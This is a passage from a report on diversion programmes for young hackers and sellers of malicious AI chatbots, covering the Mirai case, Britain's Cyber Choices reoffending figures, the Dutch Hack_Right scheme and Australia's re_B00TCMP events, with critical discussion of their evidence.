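According to Krebs on Security's *Mirai Botnet Authors Avoid Jail Time* (2018), the FBI questioned White and Jha not long after Mirai appeared in August 2016. Weeks later the group published Mirai's source code to distance themselves from it, and other people used it to build dozens of copies. The group moved on to less conspicuous crimes. From December 2016 to February 2017, Jha and Norman ran another botnet that produced fake clicks on advertisements. Krebs on Security named Jha and White as Mirai's likely creators in January 2017, while that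 botnet was still running.

The FBI's questions therefore changed what they did without making them stop, and also caused the tool to spread. If a builder of a malicious AI tool reacts to a police visit by giving away his code, there may be more tools on sale a month later than before.

The three men are famous for helping the FBI after they pleaded guilty in December 2017. They had already cooperated extensively before prosecutors charged them, according to *Government's Motion for Downward Departure* (US Department of Justice, 2018). By September 2018 they had done well over 1,000 hours of work between them. They wrote software for examining cryptocurrency wallets and helped the FBI work out which internet providers had customers infected by another botnet. Before Christmas 2017, they advised on likely attacks, since many attackers are young and have free time in the school holidays. They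 also offered to meet suspects and secretly record them.

Prosecutors asked for an 85 per cent reduction in their sentences. The judge gave each of them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, in *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*. They also had to keep helping the FBI. By then Jha had a part-time job at a security company.

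In this case, the men got legal jobs only after the police had intervened. Nobody outside the group knows when each man began to want to stop. Rational choice theory easily explains why they cooperated, because the alternative was probably prison. But the work also gave them difficult problems to solve and contact with adults who valued their skills. *Hacking Desistance* (Horgan, Anderson and Collier, 2024) describes police who act as mentors and social workers to hackers as well as watching them, and the FBI seems to have done all of this in Anchorage. The men also secretly recorded other criminals, which must have made it hard for them to go back to the forums.

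The description of their work comes from prosecutors who wanted a lighter sentence for them, so it is probably favourable. Their good behaviour on probation is also weak evidence that they had given up crime, since they had a lot to lose by reoffending.

### Relapse and the trouble with famous cases

Other people carried on after an arrest, a warning or a legal opening. Kenneth Schuchman helped build botnets that the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska (2020), describes as inspired by Mirai. He was arrested in August 2018 and went back to working on botnets while on release awaiting the outcome of his case.

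Krebs on Security describes two more offenders. One was a 21-year-old from Illinois who went to prison in 2019 for running several attack-for-hire services. More than five years earlier, the site had interviewed him and urged his father to pay more attention to his son's online activity. The other was a man from Connecticut who earned bug bounties and public thanks from telecoms companies for finding flaws in their websites, while secretly using the same flaws to sell their customers' personal data.

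We don't know how common any of this is. Interviews with people who call themselves former hackers leave out those who are hacking again and can't show how many interviewees will return to it.

Famous successes give an even more misleading picture. Hutchins is famous because he stopped WannaCry, which is a very unusual thing for a former malware seller to do. Vice has profiled Jake Davis, a former member of the hacking group LulzSec, and Cal Leeming, who went from crime to security consultancy and then founded businesses. Journalists on security sites interview people who work in security, so they are unlikely to feature a former hacker who now drives a van, or one who lost interest at 19 and trained as an accountant.

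Suppose that of 1,000 teenagers who sell malware, 700 drift into ordinary jobs, 290 continue for years and ten become well-known security researchers. Security jobs would account for at most ten of the 710 who stopped, but someone who had read only about those ten would think that security jobs are why people stop.

The famous cases also involve unusual skill. The FBI had good reason to bargain with Mirai's creators, who understood botnets better than almost anyone. Someone who has put a web page in front of a commercial chatbot has much less to offer investigators or an employer.

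### How much credit a programme deserves

If a programme had enrolled Hutchins in early 2016, it would probably now present him as its best success, although by his own account he had already decided to stop. The same programme might have made a difference when he was 15 and had not yet sold anything, by giving him the outlet he lacked.

Suppose 100 people join a programme and 80 of them have stopped building malicious AI tools two years later. If 70 would have stopped without it, the programme increased the number who stopped by ten. The largest possible increase was 30, if all 100 had stopped.

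The programme may also deserve credit for getting people to stop sooner. If the 70 who would have stopped anyway did so six months earlier, it prevented 420 months of offending. If the other ten would have continued for another three years, stopping them prevented 360 months. An evaluator who only checked whether each person had stopped after two years would count the ten and miss more than half of the benefit. To measure the full benefit, evaluators need to know when people stopped, which official records rarely show.

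A difference between 70 and 80 per cent is also hard to detect. An evaluator would need about 290 people in the programme and 290 in a comparison group to have a four-in-five chance of finding it at the usual level of statistical significance. Lin and colleagues found only eleven vendors behind the crime chatbots on sale in 2023. Even if the police identified all of them and persuaded them to take part, that would be far too few people to tell whether the programme had worked.

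## Britain's Cyber Choices programme and its reoffending figures

British police have been trying to steer young hackers away from crime since at least 2014. Their national programme is called Cyber Choices, and the police teams that deliver it are called Cyber Prevent. In January 2026 the National Crime Agency, which coordinates Cyber Choices, published reoffending figures for 1,041 people referred to the programme because someone suspected them of hacking or thought they were likely to try it. The agency did not report whether any of them had built a malicious AI tool.

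### How the programme works

Cyber Choices has no age limit, and anyone can refer someone to it. According to the Metropolitan Police, referrals often come from parents, teachers, social workers and police officers. Police also find people themselves when they get a criminal service's customer list. In 2014 they made 80 home visits to buyers of Blackshades, a program for secretly controlling other people's computers, according to *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023). A year later they made 28 visits to customers of an attack-for-hire service, whose average age was 19.

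Derbyshire County Council's *Derby and Derbyshire Cyber Choices Toolkit* (2023) lists signs that a young person may be involved in cybercrime. Some are fairly specific, such as knowing things that the child could only have learned by reading a teacher's email. Others, such as using the word "phishing" or having the Tor browser, would fit plenty of harmless teenagers. The council also passes on the National Crime Agency's view that the most reliable indicators are a high IQ, an interest in technology, social isolation and an appetite for risk. This doesn't fit well with the surveys that Wissink and colleagues pooled, where absorption in computers was barely associated with hacking and having rule-breaking friends mattered most. Adults who follow the list will probably refer some bright, lonely boys who would never have broken the law.

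Once the national team has logged a referral, a local or regional officer uses a risk assessment designed for cyber offending to look for the causes of the behaviour. Other services can help with problems beyond computing. The Independent's *Child hackers who break law helped into high-flying IT jobs*, an early account of the programme, describes a panel of police, council and health service staff that reviewed the young people referred and could arrange support with housing, mental health and social skills.

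On a typical visit, the officer talks through what police think the person has been doing and explains the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main British law against hacking. The officer suggests legal uses for the same skills and describes the possible penalties for breaking the law, including prison, the loss of computer equipment and a ban from the internet. Some people get a cease-and-desist notice, a letter telling them to stop a particular activity. The notice is only a warning, but if they carry on, prosecutors can later use it as evidence that they ignored it.

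The officer then draws up a plan, matching the risks found to charities, courses and online resources in a database that officers share. A boy who is bored at school might get a place in a hacking competition, while one whose parents have no idea what he does at night might need them to take more interest. The police also run full-day workshops with security companies, with talks on the law, training and jobs. Young participants have to bring a parent or carer. For some participants, information alone may be enough. After an early camp in 2017, IBTimes UK quoted one who now knew security work existed and wanted to do it, because it offered "the same rush, the same excitement" legally and for pay.

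The help is voluntary, and people can turn it down after hearing the warning.

Suppose a 16-year-old rents out a malware-writing chatbot to 20 people for €20 a month each, and his teacher hears him boasting about it. He seems eligible for Cyber Choices, since the Derbyshire toolkit counts making or supplying malware as cyber-dependent crime. An officer could explain that he can break the law by supplying a tool even if he never attacks anyone, which he may not know. The officer could also put him in touch with a security course and a mentor, but nothing in the usual plan would replace the €400 a month.

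### What participants told researchers

The first independent evaluation used a self-report survey. In early 2020 Bada and colleagues sent invitations by letter to 182 people who had attended a workshop or received a police visit or warning letter. Those who replied reported less offending after the police stepped in than before. People who had attended workshops did not report significantly less offending afterwards than people who had received only visits or letters, but they valued the chance to talk about their experience and hear about careers. Neither the perceived likelihood of getting caught nor the expected severity of punishment seemed to deter respondents.

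The before-and-after result is weak evidence because many of these people would have stopped anyway as they got older. Teenagers visited by the police also have good reason to tell a police-funded or police-approved survey that they now obey the law, and the researchers had no way to check their answers.

The result for workshops is hard to interpret because officers chose whom to invite partly by how serious they thought the offending was. If the workshop group started out worse and ended up about the same as the others, the workshops may have helped, but the sample was too small to settle this. The researchers call their findings preliminary and recommend a randomised controlled trial, which would randomly assign people to get either a workshop or only a visit or letter.

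### The 2026 evaluation

The National Crime Agency used official records, which participants can't embellish, but it did not run a trial. It started with 1,077 referrals made between December 2017 and April 2025. In September 2025 it looked up the names and birth dates on the Police National Computer, which holds criminal records. After dropping cases it could not match, it had 1,041 people. It then counted how many had at least one proven offence committed after their referral, and compared the results with figures from elsewhere.

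| Group and outcome | People | With a proven offence | Rate | 95% interval | Agency's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Computer Misuse Act offences | 1,041 | 6 | 0.58% | 0.3–1.3% | 1.14% |
| Everyone, any offence | 1,041 | 144 | 13.83% | 11.9–16.1% | 29.35% |
| Under 18, any offence | 842 | 127 | 15.08% | 12.8–17.7% | 32.9% |
| 18 and over, any offence | 199 | 17 | 8.54% | 5.4–13.3% | 25.8% |

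The 95 per cent interval is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count. Because the count is only six, the true rate of proven hacking offences could be half the observed rate or more than twice as high.

At least 138 of the 144 people who reoffended did so without any proven hacking offence, probably both because participants mostly got into trouble offline and because police rarely prove their online offences. The 138 might well include a participant convicted of selling a phishing chatbot, because prosecutors could treat that as fraud.

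Reoffending was highest among people referred at 14 or 15.

| Age at referral | People | With any proven offence | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | 262 | 26 | 9.9% | 6.9–14.1% |
| 14–15 | 371 | 72 | 19.4% | 15.7–23.7% |
| 16–17 | 209 | 29 | 13.9% | 9.8–19.2% |
| 18–24 | 143 | 17 | 11.9% | 7.6–18.2% |
| 25 and over | 56 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–6.4% |

About 61 per cent of the people were under 16 when they were referred. A few were under ten, the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales. WormGPT's seller was 23, which would have put him in a group of 143 people referred over more than seven years. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about adult sellers, although the agency reasonably concludes from the low adult reoffending rate that police should keep accepting adults.

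People with certain earlier offences reoffended much more often. Of the 28 with a record of common assault, 57.1 per cent reoffended, compared with 12.6 per cent of everyone else. Of the 27 with a record of criminal damage, 55.6 per cent reoffended. These teenagers look much like other young offenders, and some may need help controlling their tempers more than a coding course. Bada and colleagues cite other researchers' proposal to add material on cybercrime to ordinary youth programmes because online and offline offending overlap, and these figures give it some support.

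The agency compared a random 162 referrals with the original forms and found no errors. But the exclusions it reports don't quite match its totals. Removing the 36 people with no date of birth already takes 1,077 down to 1,041, yet the agency says it also removed or merged repeat referrals for nine people and one record from outside the period. This discrepancy hardly affects the 13.83 per cent figure, but it could matter more for hacking, where two extra cases would raise the rate from 0.58 to 0.77 per cent.

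Some people in the figures may also never have taken part. In the early years the agency did not always have confirmation that officers had done the work, so it sometimes counted cases as delivered once it had assigned them to officers. The figures therefore describe what happened to people after a referral, whether or not they took part.

### Why the benchmarks are not comparison groups

The agency says in its summary that participants committed new cyber-dependent offences at about half the rate of the benchmark, and that the real rate of desistance is probably higher. It also says that the analysis is descriptive and supports no causal claims. Readers have tended to repeat the favourable result without that caveat. AMLP Forum, a website for anti-money-laundering professionals, summarised the evaluation as a comparison with "similar offenders outside the programme", but the evaluation included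 no such offenders.

The benchmark for hacking, 1.14 per cent, comes from Maras and colleagues and is the share of teenagers in the general population who reported persistent cyber offending between the ages of 14 and 17. The agency calls this a conservative comparison because people the police already know about usually offend more than the general public. That is a fair point, but the two figures count different things. Maras and colleagues counted offences that teenagers admitted, whereas the agency counted offences that police proved. Most hacking goes unproven, so the agency's rate would be low even if the programme did nothing. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the one the agency describes.

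Even taken at face value, the difference is small. Six of the 1,041 people had a hacking offence, compared with about 12 expected at a rate of 1.14 per cent. The interval around the programme's rate, 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, includes 1.14.

Other surveys give very different numbers. Rowe's *Cyber choices* reports that in one survey, publicised by the National Crime Agency, a fifth of children aged 10 to 16 admitted doing things that break the Computer Misuse Act. Compared with that figure, the programme would seem to cut hacking by 97 per cent, which is implausible. The comparison with 1.14 per cent is wrong for the same reason, though less obviously.

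For crime in general, the Ministry of Justice reports that 32.9 per cent of under-18s and 25.8 per cent of adults with a conviction or caution commit another proven offence within a year. Cyber Choices also takes people who are only at risk of offending, so many participants may never have offended before, and the agency did not say how many had. If someone with a clean record is convicted after referral, that is a first offence, not a reoffence.

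The agency's total of 144 could have occurred even if the programme had no effect on anyone. Suppose 300 of the 1,041 people had a criminal record and 30 per cent of them, about the national rate, reoffended. That is 90 people. If another 54 of the remaining 741, or about 7 per cent, got a first conviction over the following years, the total would be 144.

The agency also set its comparison rate for the whole group slightly too low. It used 29.35 per cent, the midpoint between the adult and youth rates, but four in five participants were under 18. Weighting the two rates by the number of people in each age group gives about 31.5 per cent, which makes the programme's 13.83 per cent look slightly better. The agency acknowledges that a weighted figure would be preferable. Weighting by age does not correct for other differences between the participants and the people in the comparison group.

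The Ministry also allows one year for people to reoffend, while the agency's participants had between about five months and nearly eight years. The agency points out that a longer period gives people more time to get caught, so a low rate over several years is more impressive than a low rate over one. This is right for most participants, and it is the best argument in the programme's favour. But the Ministry waits another six months for late cases to get through the courts, which the agency did not do, and hacking cases can take far longer than that.

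### Offences that nobody proves

Nobody knows how much hacking police records miss. If, for illustration, police eventually proved an offence against one in every twenty people who committed one, the six people with proven offences would represent 120 offenders, about 11.5 per cent of the group. At one in fifty, they would represent 300. The evaluation is therefore consistent with almost no participants hacking after the programme, or with more than a quarter doing so.

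A randomised trial would provide the missing comparison group. Police would catch roughly the same share of offenders in both groups, so any difference would be due to the programme or to chance. But a trial that relied on proven hacking offences would need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1.14 to 0.57 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. The programme has received around 145 referrals a year, so finding 8,200 people would take more than half a century.

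The trial that Bada and colleagues recommend is more realistic. Everyone would get at least a visit or a letter, so police would not have to leave anyone without help, and chance would decide who also got a workshop. Researchers could ask participants in confidence what they had done, as well as checking police records. Admitted offences are much more common than proven ones, so the trial would need fewer people. If 40 per cent of the group without workshops admitted offending and the workshops cut this to 30 per cent, a trial with about 350 people in each group would usually detect the difference. Recruiting that many would take roughly five years of referrals. Participants might still lie, but both groups would have much the same reasons to do so.

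### How well diversion works for other young offenders

Criminologists have better evidence on police-led diversion for ordinary youth crime. The National Crime Agency cites a 2018 systematic review by Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere for the Campbell Collaboration, which pooled evaluations of schemes in which police diverted young people instead of sending them through the usual justice process. On average, diversion reduced reoffending by 13 per cent in relative terms, which would bring a reoffending rate of 32.9 per cent down to 28.6 per cent.

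The agency notes that its rate for under-18s, 15.08 per cent, is well below both numbers, and suggests that Cyber Choices may do better than typical diversion. We think the review suggests otherwise. The agency's rate is 54 per cent lower than the national rate of 32.9 per cent, a reduction about four times the usual effect of diversion. It is much more likely that the programme took in young people who were already less likely to offend. If Cyber Choices has the average effect, about 17.3 per cent of its under-18s would have offended without it, or 146 people instead of 127. Preventing 19 young people from offending is worthwhile, but nearly all of the gap with the national rate would be due to the kind of young people who took part.

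Even the 13 per cent may not apply to Cyber Choices. The pooled studies compared diversion with ordinary processing by the justice system, and some of the benefit may come from sparing young people that experience. Computing at School's *Cyber Choices student referral* also describes avoiding criminalisation as an aim of the British programme. But a boy whose teacher refers him for boasting about a denial-of-service attack might otherwise have had no contact with the police, in which case the programme increases his involvement with the authorities.

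Bada and colleagues list several ways in which prevention programmes for offline crime may have made things worse. Young people who think police have treated them unfairly may become defiant. Others may start to see themselves as criminals after being treated that way, or show off a police warning to their friends as a badge of honour. This last risk seems real for hackers, who care a great deal about what other hackers think of them. Schemes that try to frighten young people with harsh conditions, such as boot camps, have not deterred them and may increase offending.

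Cyber Choices may still be worthwhile. Its officers offer practical help, which makes it more like programmes that have worked than like a boot camp, and it probably costs very little compared with a serious attack. A 13 per cent reduction would be a reasonable guess at its effect on crime in general, but there is no good basis for estimating its effect on hacking, and even less for estimating its effect on the sale of malicious tools.

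### The Transport for London hackers

In July 2026 a court sentenced Owen Flowers, 18, and Thalha Jubair, 20, to five and a half years each in prison for breaking into the systems of Transport for London, which runs the capital's buses and Underground. Police had known about both men for years. The intrusion lasted from 31 August to 3 September 2024 and ended only when the organisation cut off all remote access to its network. Its 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person, and the National Crime Agency puts the loss and recovery costs at £29 million. Both men belonged to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly English-speaking hackers. They did not build malicious AI tools, but they had the skill and the time online that a serious builder might also have.

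Police had visited Flowers at home in October 2023, soon after he turned 16. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair Sentencing Remarks* (2026), officers served him with a cease-and-desist notice for making hoax calls to the emergency services and offered him an intervention meant to steer him towards legal and ethical paths, which he declined. By the time of the London attack, less than a year later, he was on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies. Three days after the attack ended, police arrested him at home while he was breaking into the systems of two American healthcare providers.

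Jubair's history was longer. Police first arrested him in February 2021, when he was 14, according to The Chiswick Calendar's *Teenagers who hacked TfL causing millions of pounds of damage jailed* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that he had 22 earlier convictions. In 2023 a court gave him an 18-month youth rehabilitation order, a community sentence for under-18s, for hacking with a group called Lapsus$. He was still serving it when he attacked Transport for London. His lawyers said that he had been lonely and suicidal, and that older criminals had in effect groomed him. The judge considered him persistent and undeterred by police or the courts. The sentencing remarks do not mention Cyber Choices in connection with Jubair.

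Neither man is known to have completed the programme, so the case can't show that it fails people who do. Jubair's case is evidence about court orders, while Flowers's shows the limits of an offer that people can refuse. Officers went to see Flowers about hoax calls, and if they did not yet know how good he was at hacking, that may or may not have made a difference.

The judge thought both men were driven mainly by "selfish bravado". Flowers recorded the attack and broadcast its progress to a small audience of other enthusiasts. In principle, Cyber Choices is for people like him, who enjoy a difficult problem and want others to see them solve it. But a beginners' workshop can't offer a 16-year-old much status if he already has admirers who watch him break into real networks. Marcus Hutchins says that seeing the harm made him want to stop, but telling Flowers about the harm might not have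 helped. According to the CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*, Flowers told others in a chat that locking a hospital company's systems might kill an elderly patient on life support, and threatened to do it anyway.

The case also shows how long a hacking offence can take to reach the records. The two men attacked Transport for London in September 2024 and pleaded guilty 21 months later, in June 2026. Nobody outside the agency knows whether Flowers is one of the 1,041 people in its evaluation. If he is, the attack would not have counted against the programme, because the agency took its data in September 2025. The extra six months that the Ministry of Justice allows would not have been long enough.

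If his conviction had counted, the number of people with a proven hacking offence would have risen from six to seven. In the reoffending rate, a £29 million attack counts the same as a boy logging into his school's network with a teacher's account. A programme could divert a hundred curious beginners and still fail to prevent most of the damage if the few people who do the most harm refuse to take part.

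City of London Police want courts to be able to impose Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which could limit the devices and online services a person may use. A senior officer described the result to the National Crime Agency as a kind of "digital prison", though he said the aim was also to help offenders use technology legally. The orders would not require the person's consent, but they would rely on someone noticing breaches. Flowers had already broken bail conditions on his use of devices.

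### People who do it for money

Bada and colleagues describe the people who receive police visits and letters as mainly young men and boys, 17 on average, who have paid to use a hacking tool or service out of curiosity or to prove themselves. Most of them are not trying to make money, whereas builders of malicious AI tools are sellers, and many of them want the income.

The 2026 evaluation has a little evidence about people who had already offended for money. Of the 15 participants with an earlier offence of making a false representation for gain, a form of fraud, six (40 per cent) committed another proven offence, compared with 13.4 per cent of the other participants. With only 15 people, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent, so we can't say how much worse they did. The new offences may not have been online or for money.

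The National Crime Agency thinks the result fits its officers' view that financially motivated offenders need different help from what the programme now provides. It has also found that these offenders are more likely to move on to more serious offending. It suggests a separate track for them, with blunter messages about the law and its penalties, closer supervision by responsible adults, and supervised ways to earn money legally. Young people motivated by curiosity would stay on the existing path. The agency has only suggested this for consideration, so there are no results yet.

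Supervised paid work matters most for builders. For the imaginary 16-year-old with the €400 chatbot, it would mean something he could start within weeks, perhaps testing a local company's website under supervision. That would cost money and need a company willing to take him. Bug bounties are no longer an easy option for beginners.

It would also have to reach the right people. The agency's spokesperson, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said that only a small number of attacks on Britain come from people in Britain whose motives include notoriety, and that criminals in other countries carry out the vast majority for money.

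## Dutch and other programmes that bring in security companies

Since 2018, Dutch police and prosecutors have sent some young hackers to security companies through a programme called Hack_Right. A company can offer things that a police officer can't, such as hard technical problems, older colleagues with the same interests and perhaps a reference. Researchers have studied how well the Dutch authorities designed and ran Hack_Right and a related one-day event, but did not measure whether participants offended less afterwards. They studied young people interested in hacking, not builders of malicious AI tools.

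### How Hack_Right works

Hack_Right takes first-time offenders aged 12 to 23. They must confess, have no significant criminal record and be willing to change, according to CyberScoop's *Teenage hackers are offered a second chance under European experiment*. Prosecutors can use the programme instead of the usual criminal procedure or in addition to it, according to the evaluation *An alternative for young hackers?*. Participants complete assignments at a company. Some assignments are about the offence itself, some teach ethical hacking (looking for flaws with the owner's permission), and others involve making a technical product.

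Floor Jansen, the Dutch police officer who founded the programme, described a student who broke into his school's system and changed his age to 19, which let him miss more days. He got a 20-hour programme under a probation officer and a two-day assignment about following the rules. Jansen also described how ordinary a first offence can feel. A teenager can buy a program for controlling other people's computers for $40 on the open web and call a help desk if he can't work it. Subscribing to a crime chatbot probably feels similarly ordinary.

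The programme is small. In its first year 11 young people took part, while police were arresting about 70 a year for cybercrime, according to NL Times' *Dutch police send young hackers to intern at IT companies* (2018). The Daily Swig, a security news site, later reported about ten participants and 100 arrests a year. Twenty companies joined as partners in November 2019, about two for each participant. Staff time probably limited the programme more than the number of companies did, because Jansen's team had to tailor much of the material to each case. In the 2021–22 session the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the probation service, the child protection board and Halt, the youth crime agency, were all using the Hack_Right approach.

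A young Dutch builder of a malicious AI tool might be admitted to the programme. Jansen said most participants had been prosecuted for denial-of-service attacks, hacking or phishing, so a 19-year-old who rented out a phishing chatbot would resemble them. WormGPT's seller was just within the age limit, and he could have counted as a first-time offender if the police had never caught him before.

An introduction to a security company is a small reward for a boy who attacks his school's network, though it may seem unfair that his law-abiding classmate doesn't get one. Hardly anyone would commit a crime to get it, since they would also have to be caught, confess and spend 20 unpaid hours with a probation officer.

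The objection is stronger for people who have made a lot of money. A builder who earned €30,000 from a crime chatbot and then got a job through the programme would have done better than an honest graduate, and other sellers would notice. Prosecutors could reduce the problem by confiscating the profits first. It would also help to open some of the same opportunities to young people who have done nothing wrong, as the Dutch one-day event does.

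### What the evaluators found

*An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (Schiks, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2024) evaluates the first 14 completed Hack_Right placements. It draws on programme documents, case records and 28 interviews with people who designed Hack_Right, imposed it on suspects, ran it or went through it.

*Hack_Right*, a summary of the project from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, reports that the content differed from one participant to the next. The people who ran the placements were generally satisfied, but the participants were more critical. The participants' view probably deserves more weight, because companies and officials who gave their time to a good cause want to believe that it worked, while a young offender has little to gain from complaining to a researcher.

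Schiks and colleagues concluded that Hack_Right needed a stronger theoretical basis and more consistent delivery. They also found that the evidence for particular causes of cyber offending was still fragile. This makes any programme of this kind hard to design, because staff can't tell which assignment would help a boy if they don't know whether he hacks out of boredom, loneliness or a wish to impress his friends.

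The study can't show whether Hack_Right reduces reoffending, because it had no comparison group and 14 people are too few. If police would normally catch one in ten such offenders committing another crime within a few years, there would be a 23 per cent chance that none of the 14 got caught again, even if the programme did nothing. The content also varied, so an average result for 14 different programmes would not show which one to repeat.

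The Daily Swig reported at the pilot stage that there was no evidence of participants committing further crimes, but that the authorities were not taking this at face value and had asked for an independent study. Their caution was justified, because one of the first participants, by his own account, went back to illegal hacking in 2020, within months of finishing.

### One participant's three days

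Dissent (2023) interviewed Pepijn, a Dutchman known online as Umbreon, for the website DataBreaches.net in *Umbreon Unplugged*. He was 21 and in custody, awaiting trial on charges that included hacking, extortion and money laundering.

Police first came to Pepijn's home when he was about 12, after he lost his temper with someone on Skype and used 40 websites he had broken into to knock that person offline. They let him off with a warning. At about 16, bored a few weeks into a computing course, he did something to his school's network that he isn't allowed to describe. Instead of suspending him, the director had him write 30 to 50 pages about the school's security, with recommendations and some reflection on what he had done, and then moved him up a year because the course was too easy.

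About a year later the police reached his case and offered him Hack_Right. He spent two days at a security firm. Nobody had prepared a confidentiality agreement, so the staff couldn't tell him about their work, and he sat in the office practising on Hack The Box, a website with systems that people are allowed to break into. Afterwards he made a five-slide presentation at home in 15 minutes and gave it to staff at Halt. He says that nobody assessed his mental health, offered his family support or followed up. That evening he asked the firm's chief executive for information and advice. The chief executive promised to send it but never did. When he tried to reach Hack_Right a year later, his contact had left.

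This is one man's account, given while he faced serious charges. But he didn't blame the programme for his later choices, and agreed that it couldn't fairly be held responsible for crimes committed years afterwards. His story also fits what the evaluators heard about uneven content and critical participants. Others may have had a far better placement.

The school seems to have done what Hack_Right was meant to do. It gave Pepijn work that used his skill, benefited from the result and offered him a more demanding course. Pepijn says he was sure afterwards that he wouldn't cause more trouble at school, but he hadn't thought much about hacking elsewhere. Even a good response to one incident may not prevent others.

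He had also been on forums since 2014 and had done some illegal things in 2016 and 2017, but police knew only about the school. A programme for first-time offenders takes people the police have caught for the first time, who may have been offending for years. The right amount of help for a beginner is probably too little for someone with years of experience.

Having a job didn't stop him either. He found one after leaving school, worked from home during the pandemic, got bored and started again. The charges cover August 2020 onwards, and he became much more active in 2021. In 2022 he gave a conference talk and had colleagues at DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that warns organisations about flaws in their systems.

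Pepijn advises others who want to stop to get rid of their stolen databases and logins. His own collection earned him a reputation and made it too easy to carry on. For someone who builds malicious AI tools, the equivalents are the server, the customer list and the seller's account on a forum. A programme could ask the builder to hand these over on the first day, which would also take the tool off sale.

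### A one-day event for people the police haven't caught

Hack_Right comes after an offence, but the Dutch police's Cyber Offender Prevention Squad also runs a voluntary one-day event for people aged 12 to 25 who are good with computers and inclined to test legal limits online. Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede (2024), in *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* ("Keeping young ICT talent on the right path"), evaluated the plan for the event and observed three of the events in 2022 and 2023. They left out the event's name because the invitations mention talent but not crime, and they didn't want an invited teenager to find the report by searching for the name.

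The police want to avoid labelling participants as future criminals. But a 15-year-old may trust the police less if he later finds out why they were interested in him, and someone like him is likely to find out.

Recruitment starts with guest lessons in schools and advertisements on social media, which lead to an online test. The test has technical tasks and statements to agree or disagree with, such as that most of the person's friends are online or that he sometimes cheats in games. Those who do well are invited to an event, where up to 60 participants move between sessions in groups of no more than 15. Police officers explain the law and play video games with them, people from security and games companies describe their jobs, an ethical hacker talks about difficult moral choices, and there is a hacking challenge with a prize. Parents and teachers have their own programme.

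Across the three events, 736 people finished the test, the organisers invited 403, and 97 came, about a quarter of those invited. The researchers think that distance, timing and police involvement may all have kept people away. Many who passed the test never got an invitation because they hadn't left their contact details.

These losses probably aren't random, so they matter more than you would expect from the numbers. A boy who has been selling malware has good reasons not to give the police his details or spend a Saturday with them. The organisers also invited many people who had scored low on risk but high on skill. Skill is only weakly related to hacking among young people, so places may well have gone to talented teenagers who would never have broken the law. One of the developers said that including them did no harm. The researchers want an organisation outside the justice system to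 run the event, with police as guests.

Most participants enjoyed the day. Of the 97, 63 filled in a questionnaire. They found the sessions on the law and on security jobs useful, and in two of the three events they liked the ethical hacker's talk best. They learned less from gaming with the police, and some had hoped for more hacking. In the two later surveys, most said the day had motivated them to develop their skills in a positive way. People often feel motivated right after an enjoyable day, so these answers are weak evidence of what they did a month later.

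One developer called 50 participants a pinprick compared with the number of young people in the country, and feared that a one-off event unconnected to the rest of their lives wouldn't change their behaviour. The researchers didn't try to measure the event's effect, because it was too new, and recommended improving it before anyone did.

### The risk of training better criminals

The same researchers considered whether such a day could do harm. At each event they saw exchanges between staff and young people that they judged risky. One speaker demonstrated a hacking device without stressing that using it requires permission. Some staff talked about the participants as cyber offenders, though the plan was supposed to prevent such talk. Some participants boasted about their criminal skills.

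The researchers also questioned the police's aim of making participants understand that they leave traces online and aren't anonymous. They asked what would stop this from teaching participants to leave fewer traces.

The technical lessons probably pose little danger. Nobody becomes a capable hacker in a day or in Hack_Right's 20 hours, and anyone can practise on sites like Hack The Box for as long as they want. Putting a web page in front of a commercial chatbot takes ordinary programming, which schools already teach. Pepijn says he became much more active once his skills improved, but not where he improved them.

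The people participants meet may matter more. Friends who break rules are the strongest known risk factor for hacking in young people, and the event brings together dozens of teenagers partly because they seem inclined to break rules. The police rely on small groups and an attentive leader to prevent trouble, but at one event organisers chose the leaders at the last minute. Andriessen and colleagues point out that even if leaders can watch conversations at the event, they can't see the messages participants send each other afterwards. The event also has its own Discord server, where participants can stay in touch. The researchers thought this promising but wanted someone to study its side effects.

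On the other hand, many of these teenagers can already easily meet criminals online. The event at least introduces them to professionals, and some of the teenagers helped each other during the sessions. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

Hack_Right avoids most of this risk because it places people one at a time. But the participant may have nobody his own age to impress, and impressing peers is much of what draws newcomers to forums. A company could pair him with its youngest employees.

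### Australia's re_B00TCMP

Australia has a similar one-day event called re_B00TCMP, which a cybercrime centre led by the Australian Federal Police runs with schools, state police and companies. The first took place at an e-sports arena in Sydney in March 2024, and the centre picked 18 students aged 14 to 17 for their curiosity and skill. All were boys, and no girls had expressed interest, according to Information Age's *AFP trying to keep teen hackers out of jail*.

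The programme has since spread. In June 2025, 30 young people from 11 schools and colleges attended an event in Hobart, according to the Tasmanian Government's *AFP re_BOOTCMP Tasmania Program*. The Australian Cyber Collaboration Centre's *Adelaide re_B00TCMP* describes an event where the main speaker was a former teenage hacker who now works in security. A speaker like this can talk about moving from hacking to security work in a way that a police officer can't. However, his career also shows that a person can hack as a teenager and do well, which is not the lesson the police intend.

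The Tasmanian Government's guide for companies taking part in 2026, *re_B00TCMP Tasmania Pilot Program*, promises follow-up contact with mentors and a half-day session alongside the main event. If the mentoring happens, it would address the Dutch developer's main worry. The guide explicitly describes the event as cybercrime prevention for students who are good at IT and may be curious about crossing some online boundaries.

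The organisers recruit through schools, which affects whom they find. Seven of the ten hackers in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* had done badly at school. A teacher asked to name the most impressive IT student may not think of the boy who sleeps through lessons because he was online until four in the morning. The police could ask teachers about students who know far more than their marks suggest.

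### The United States

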